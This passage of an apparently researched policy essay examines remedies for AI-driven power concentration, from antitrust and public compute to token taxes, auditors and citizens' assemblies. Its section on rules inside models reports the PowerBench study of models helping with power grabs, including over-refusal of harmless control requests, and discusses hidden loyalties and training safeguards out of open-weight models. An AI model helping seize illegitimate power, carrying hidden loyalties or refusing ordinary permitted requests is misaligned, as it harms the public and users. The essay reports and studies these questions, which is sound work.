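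The expectation that rivals would catch up quickly is better supported. If open-weight models trailed Mythos Preview in cyber capabilities by their usual lag, anyone could have downloaded a comparable model by about November.

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, not while companies develop it. The July attack on Hugging Face counts against that assumption because it happened during a test. Resilience still helped, because Hugging Face detected the attack itself.

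The evidence on whether AI favours defenders is mixed. Glasswing's partners found thousands of flaws that attackers might otherwise have found first, but they could not fix them as quickly as they found them, and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that attackers can use AI without first making slow organisational changes, and that restricting access might help for a short time. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient", because many schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies still have weak defences.

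*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's premise that AI is a normal technology but says their policies may be right. It argues that a technology isn't normal just because its effects are gradual at first, and that an abnormal technology makes it even more important not to slow down defenders while adversaries improve their attacks. Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue for dispersing power over AI, it argues that the United States and its allies should keep control of AI's direction.

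The disagreement over cyber models is mostly about how long to restrict them. A few months' delay can be worthwhile if defenders use it to fix the software that most people depend on. A permanent restriction would need much stronger enforcement, probably including limits on open-weight models, and would give the same few organisations a lasting advantage.

### Would one government project be safer?

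The United States government could merge the country's leading AI laboratories into a national project. American firms would no longer have to race one another, and security might improve. Elected officials would make the main decisions instead of chief executives. But the United States would still be racing China, and might race harder with the government's full resources committed to the project.

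The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the obvious precedent. Bostrom recounts that many of its scientists justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, but kept working after Germany's defeat. After the war, many wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence over policy. The American monopoly lasted only four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

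The US government's order to Anthropic in June shows a strength and a weakness of official control. The government got two models switched off the day it sent the order, a speed that public institutions lacked before the Hugging Face attack. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order gave no specific details of the security concern. The company reviewed what it believed was the evidence and said that other public models could find the same minor flaws. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

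Anthropic had a commercial interest in making that argument, and the government may have known something it could not reveal. Outsiders had no way to judge. According to Wingrove and Metz, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the department when the department partly relented.

The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release procedures for future models, and report malicious use. The department kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Foreign customers would have even less say over a model that the American government owned outright.

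In June, the company and the government could at least contradict each other in public. A national project would put ownership, access and authority under the same government that commands the army and the police. An official who objected could resign or leak information but, unlike a separate company, could not withhold the model.

Congress could keep oversight of a national AI project separate from the project itself, but experience with atomic energy suggests this is difficult. In 1946 it put the American atomic programme under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and set up a congressional committee to oversee it. The commission later had to promote nuclear power while regulating its safety, and critics complained that it neglected safety. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the two jobs to different agencies. A national AI project would have the same conflict if the officials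 responsible for winning the race also decided when a model was safe. The project would be safer than private developers only if courts, legislators and independent inspectors could stop it, and they would need that power before the project had the most capable AI.

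## What could preserve the capacity to respond?

The many proposed remedies would block different steps by which concentrated power could leave society unable to respond. Some would spread control over AI among more organisations. Others would give ordinary people something they could withhold as leverage, help outsiders learn of dangers sooner, or train AI systems to refuse to help with power grabs. Courts and independent inspectors, which are also among the proposals, would be useful whether a government or a private company built the most capable AI.

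### Antitrust

Antitrust law addresses the first link, in which control gathers in a few firms. If a company has gained or kept a monopoly illegally, a court can break it up (a structural remedy) or order it to change its conduct (a behavioural remedy). American courts have used both, but slowly. The table's dates for Google's search case come from PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* and a brief by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

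| Case | Complaint | Remedy ordered or agreed | Took effect | Years from complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | November 1906 | May 1911 | December 1911 | 5 |
| AT&T | November 1974 | January 1982 | January 1984 | 9 |
| Google search | October 2020 | December 2025 | February 2026, except data sharing | More than 5 |
| Google advertising technology | January 2023 | September 2026 | 60 days after the final judgment | Almost 4 at the earliest |

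The Supreme Court split Standard Oil, John D. Rockefeller's company, into more than 30 firms. Shareholders received a stake in each, so at first the same people owned them all, and Rockefeller grew richer as the shares rose. The AT&T break-up did more for competition. AT&T gave up its local telephone networks, and its share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% to less than half by the late 1990s. In 2005 one of the separated local companies bought AT&T and took its name.

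Neither Google case has led to a break-up. In the search case, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally protected its monopoly by paying to be the default search engine. According to a filing by the US Department of Justice, he ordered Google to share search data with competitors and supply them with results, but refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that he also imposed a six-year ban on exclusive distribution contracts for Google's Gemini AI app.

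By May 2026 Google had not had to share any data, because nobody had settled the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or which competitors qualified (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google wants AI companies such as OpenAI excluded. At the end of October the judge complained about continuing delays (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). An appeals court will hear arguments in January (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

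In the advertising case, Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had illegally tied its exchange, where websites sell advertising space, to the software they use to manage that space. The government wanted Google to sell the exchange, but Brinkema called structural remedies such as a sale "neither realistic nor needed". Under precedent, a court can order a sale only if there is a significant causal connection between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, and the government had not shown one, according to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*. Google must instead stop tying the two products, offer its bids to competing software and accept a monitor who can inspect its source code. The government wanted these rules to last 15 years, but they will last six, according to The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust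 monitor, US judge finds*.

Brinkema had practical reasons for caution. During the trial she doubted that Google could find a suitable buyer, and thought the market might change completely within a few years, according to Digiday's *Why Google’s ad business escaped a breakup*. Appeals could also have delayed a sale for years, while behavioural rules could start within a year. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two rulings change very little about Google's monopolies. The European Commission has said that only a sale would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

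An earlier AT&T case supports the critics. In 1956 the company settled by licensing its existing patents for free, and avoided a breakup. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that other firms, especially young and small ones, then built more on those patents. But this did not happen in telephone equipment, where AT&T could still shut competitors out.

A more basic limit of antitrust for AI is that being large is legal. A developer that leads because it can afford more chips may have broken no rule. Court cases also take too long. If the compute used to train frontier models grew fivefold a year, it would grow about 3,000-fold (5⁵) in the five years that the search case took to reach a final judgment. Marciniak considers competition enforcement necessary but not sufficient. Enforcement can also backfire. A president could threaten unfriendly companies with lawsuits and spare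 allies, and a break-up could intensify the race between developers.

### Public compute

Governments can also build computing capacity and lend it to people outside the large firms. Marciniak argues that universities need enough of it to test companies' claims and identify risks without depending on those companies. This research requires far less hardware than competing with them.

Isambard-AI, a British public supercomputer that opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, which gives it roughly a thousandth of the computing power Google owned at the end of that year. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024 and has given hundreds of projects time on government and commercial systems. Companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of that capacity, so researchers still relied partly on firms they might want to criticise.

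In September 2025, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published its weights, its training methods and the means to reconstruct its training data, so outsiders can examine it much more thoroughly than a commercial model. However, it was much less capable than the leading models.

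Public computing clusters also fall behind quickly. If the world's AI compute kept tripling each year, a cluster that began with 1% of the total would have about 0.1% two years later. To maintain their share, governments would have to keep buying chips, mostly from the same few suppliers. Governments would also decide who could use the clusters, and could turn away researchers whose work embarrassed them.

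### Taxing the use of AI

If AI replaced most workers, governments would lose much of their income from taxing work. Irwin and colleagues, who propose a tax on the use of AI, cite a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most a government could raise from labour, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that capital owners receive, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 1, the maximum is 37.5% of GDP when labour receives 60% of income, and about 9% when labour receives 10%.

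Irwin and colleagues propose replacing some of the lost revenue with a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write. Developers usually charge by the token, so the tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. The customer's country would collect it, which would give countries without AI companies a share of the revenue.

A developer could cheat by under-reporting its tokens, so the cloud company running the model would check the developer's figures against its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model. Norway similarly taxes oil at an official price so that companies cannot understate what they received. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet made the first two methods work. They also suggest an international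 register of advanced chips, because a firm could escape the tax by running an open-weight model on its own hardware.

The tax would cover only AI sold to final consumers. A bank that replaced its accounts department with AI would apparently pay nothing, even though replacing workers this way is how they lose their leverage. Irwin and colleagues expect the tax to raise a steady amount as models become more efficient, because a given task still takes the same number of tokens. That would be true of a fixed charge per token, but this tax is a percentage of the price, so it would raise less as prices fall.

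Governments have tried something similar with digital services taxes, which apply to large technology companies' local revenue. Britain's raises hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Canada cancelled its tax in June 2025, hours before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that a group of countries could better resist such pressure.

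Even a successful token tax would protect public services more than people's leverage, because a state funded mainly by the tax would resemble a rentier state, which depends little on taxing its citizens.

### Owning part of the industry

People might keep more influence if they owned some of the AI that replaced them. A government could buy shares on the public's behalf through a sovereign wealth fund, which Irwin and colleagues list as a possible supplement to their tax. Buying the shares would be expensive, since 10% of Nvidia alone would have cost about $500 billion in October 2025. A government might instead ask for shares in return for subsidies, land or contracts.

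Alaska's oil fund shows that such a scheme can pay residents for decades but may give them little control over it. Opponents of the 2016 dividend cut sued, but the state's Supreme Court upheld the cut.

Giving shares directly to individuals would make the income harder to take back, but people can sell shares. In 1992 Russia began giving almost every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold their vouchers cheaply, and managers and financiers ended up with much of the country's industry. A rule against selling would prevent this, though people in an emergency might resent it.

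Ownership also brings influence only if the shares carry enough votes. Even if the public owned most of Meta's ordinary shares, Mark Zuckerberg could outvote it. To give people influence, a scheme would need voting rights that a founder could not override and a way for millions of owners to agree on how to use them.

### Bargaining over data

AI developers also need people to write, photograph and discover things that models can learn from. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that these people should negotiate together. Information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Whoever has the most computing power and customers can then collect most of its value.

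Suppose two newspapers hold the same information, worth $10 million to an AI developer. The developer needs it from only one of them, so the newspapers undercut each other until the price is close to zero. If they negotiate together, they can ask for up to $10 million. Vincent and colleagues propose that journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users also bargain together, by pooling the rights to their data through trusted organisations called data intermediaries. An intermediary could demand payment, reports on how a company uses the data, or limits on what the company's models may do, and could withhold the data if the company refused.

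The newspapers in this example have formed a cartel, so Vincent and colleagues want governments to create exemptions from antitrust law. They doubt that regulation alone would be enough, given AI companies' political influence. They also doubt that open models would be enough, since people still need capital to profit from them.

A 2023 Canadian law pressed Google and Meta to pay news publishers. It gave publishers leverage only over a company that wanted to keep showing their work. Google did, and agreed to pay C$100 million a year through a single collective. Meta instead blocked news on its platforms in Canada.

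Copyright law also affects how much producers can withhold. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle a class action over pirated copies. But the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors' strong claim concerned only the piracy. A developer that can train on any book it buys has little reason to negotiate with its author. Higher data prices could also increase concentration, because the richest developers could pay them most easily.

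### Whistleblowers and auditors

Employees can alert outsiders to dangers inside a company. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 large American corporate frauds and found that employees exposed about 17% of them. In healthcare, where whistleblowers can receive part of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities for exposing the fraud.

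Legal protection can reduce the risk to employees who speak out, as California's SB 53 tries to do for staff at frontier developers. 80,000 Hours suggests that stronger protection would also make it harder for a company's insiders to conspire. Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists revealed it.

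Whistleblower rewards would be harder to arrange for AI than for fraud, since a dangerous decision may be legal and produce no fine to share. Companies might also respond to rewards by telling fewer employees about sensitive projects. And if AI did most of the work, fewer people could object.

Auditors placed inside a company can look for problems without waiting for an employee to come forward. A randomised experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, showed that their usefulness depends heavily on who pays them. Each plant normally chose and paid its own pollution auditor, and the auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues had some plants use randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and faced spot checks. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and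 the plants reduced their pollution.

An AI auditor would need similar independence and access to training runs, internal records and staff. It should also be free to choose which events it examines. OpenAI's outside reviewers did not have that freedom after the Hugging Face attack. The voluntary White House accord does not guarantee any of these conditions.

Stationing inspectors on site is not enough either. The American nuclear regulator has kept inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, and they were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate through the steel of the reactor's lid. When workers found the damage in 2002, only about a centimetre of metal lining was left there. The regulator moves its inspectors to new sites every few years to keep them from growing too close to the staff. Even a vigilant AI auditor would need the power to stop a test, or quick access to someone who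 had it.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Its effect depends largely on what the government has agreed to do with those recommendations.

In 2004 British Columbia asked 160 citizens to consider a new voting system and promised a referendum on their proposal. Almost 58% of voters supported it, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens and a judge recommended legalising abortion in 2017. Parliament called a referendum, held in May 2018, and 66% of voters chose to lift the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron told 150 citizens in 2019 that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter", but no rule required him to, and he rejected some and weakened others.

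In 2024 Taiwan used a shorter process to address fraudulent advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. The government invited a random sample of people to discuss the problem, and 447 of them deliberated online in small groups, with AI helping to summarise their views. That summer the legislature passed a law making platforms responsible for checking who pays for advertisements.

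Assemblies are best suited to questions that can wait. Ireland took about 18 months from the assembly's first meeting to the vote. That would be fast enough to decide who may own AI infrastructure, but too slow to respond to an attack that lasts three days. Governments can also use an assembly to delay a decision, or ask it a question so narrow that the answer changes nothing. A law requiring parliament to vote on an assembly's recommendations by a fixed date would make them harder to ignore.

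### Rules inside the models

If AI systems take over the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, developers could train them to refuse orders, as those people sometimes have. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how its Claude models should think and behave. It asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate power grabs have historically needed, and to consider whether someone seeking power uses a fair process, remains accountable and acts openly. Claude should refuse to help with illegitimate concentrations of power even if Anthropic asks. In its Model Spec, a similar document, OpenAI rules out using its models for large-scale manipulation or to erode participation in civic processes.

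In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested how 24 AI models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones, respond when someone asks for help with gaining power or taking it away. They wrote 576 such requests, set in workplaces, governments, markets and elsewhere. They added 192 control requests, such as requests for dark fiction, that shift no power but that a cautious model might refuse for other reasons. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

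| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses any | 3.1% |
| Someone else loses power and the user gains none | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from someone else | 23.6% |
| Control | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused most often when the user wanted to take someone else's power. They refused 13.8% of these requests when the target was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. This is encouraging, but the models still gave at least partial help with most requests to take power from a society. The models' average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35%, so a user could choose a more compliant model.

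The answers also depended on who asked. When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse a request about power roughly doubled. Models were more willing to help people from other countries take power from Americans than the reverse, wherever the developer was based. But they slightly favoured American users who wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone. These differences were small, at most 1.7 percentage points in raw refusal rates between the American and Chinese sides. With all requests about power combined, models refused users who already dominated their field slightly more often than newcomers, but the effect was too weak to detect in any one type of request.

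Martorell and colleagues also translated the requests into seven other languages. Individual models refused noticeably more often in some languages than in others, but those languages varied from model to model. The average refusal rate across models differed by no more than 5 percentage points between any two of the eight languages.

PowerBench does not directly test the rules Anthropic and OpenAI published, because those rules concern illegitimate power and the researchers left out requests involving harmful or illegal means. Helping someone compete for a promotion may be reasonable, so a higher refusal rate isn't always better. The researchers also recorded only the first answer, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. They did not test whether a persistent user could get help, or whether that help would change who holds power.

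Tests of public models cannot show what a developer does with its private ones. Anthropic applies its constitution to its main, generally available models and says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The company could also rewrite the constitution or train a new model without it. xAI changed Grok's political answers within a day of a complaint from Elon Musk, and an executive planning a power grab would have a much stronger motive to alter a model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the rules out of it.

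Published rules still have some value because employees can refuse to break them, journalists can compare them with what the models do, and a court might treat a secret exception as deception. They would be much more useful if outsiders could check a developer's internal models for hidden loyalties and if no single executive could change the training. But a government can punish a company for its rules, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic.

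### When one actor's loss is another's gain

In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar warns that taking power from one actor can make it easier for another to get too much. Stricter government oversight, for example, might stop a company from seizing power but help officials who want to seize it. People in authority could also remove safeguards that became inconvenient. Talking about the danger might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or persuade them to do it before someone else does.

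This warning applies to most of these remedies. A token tax would enrich the state, government auditors would learn companies' secrets, and rules written by a developer would give that developer a say over what its customers, including governments, can do. Hadshar thinks remedies such as transparency and checks for hidden loyalties would be harder to misuse. Sharing the results among several bodies would also help, because it would be harder for any one of them to silence an auditor who reported to a legislature and a court as well as a ministry.

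| Remedy | Link it would break | Strongest evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antitrust | Control gathers in a few firms | AT&T's break-up opened long-distance calls to competition | Takes years and requires illegal conduct |
| Public compute | Control gathers in a few firms | Switzerland trained and published an open model | Tiny beside the largest firms |
| Token tax | People lose leverage | Digital services taxes raise money | Untried, and could make the state depend on AI firms |
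| Shared ownership | People lose leverage | Alaska has paid dividends for decades | Governments can cut payments, and people can sell shares |
| Bargaining over data | People lose leverage | Google pays Canadian publishers through a collective | Developers can walk away or use other data |
| Whistleblower protection | Dangers go unnoticed | Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds studied | Fewer staff to speak up as AI replaces them |
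| Auditors inside firms | States cannot check firms | Independent auditors in Gujarat reported more honestly | Little use without power to stop a project |
| Citizens' assemblies | The public cannot deliberate and decide | Ireland's led to a referendum and a change in the law | Slow, and governments can ignore them |
| Rules inside models | AI replaces people who might refuse | All 24 models in PowerBench resisted taking power most | The developer can change them |
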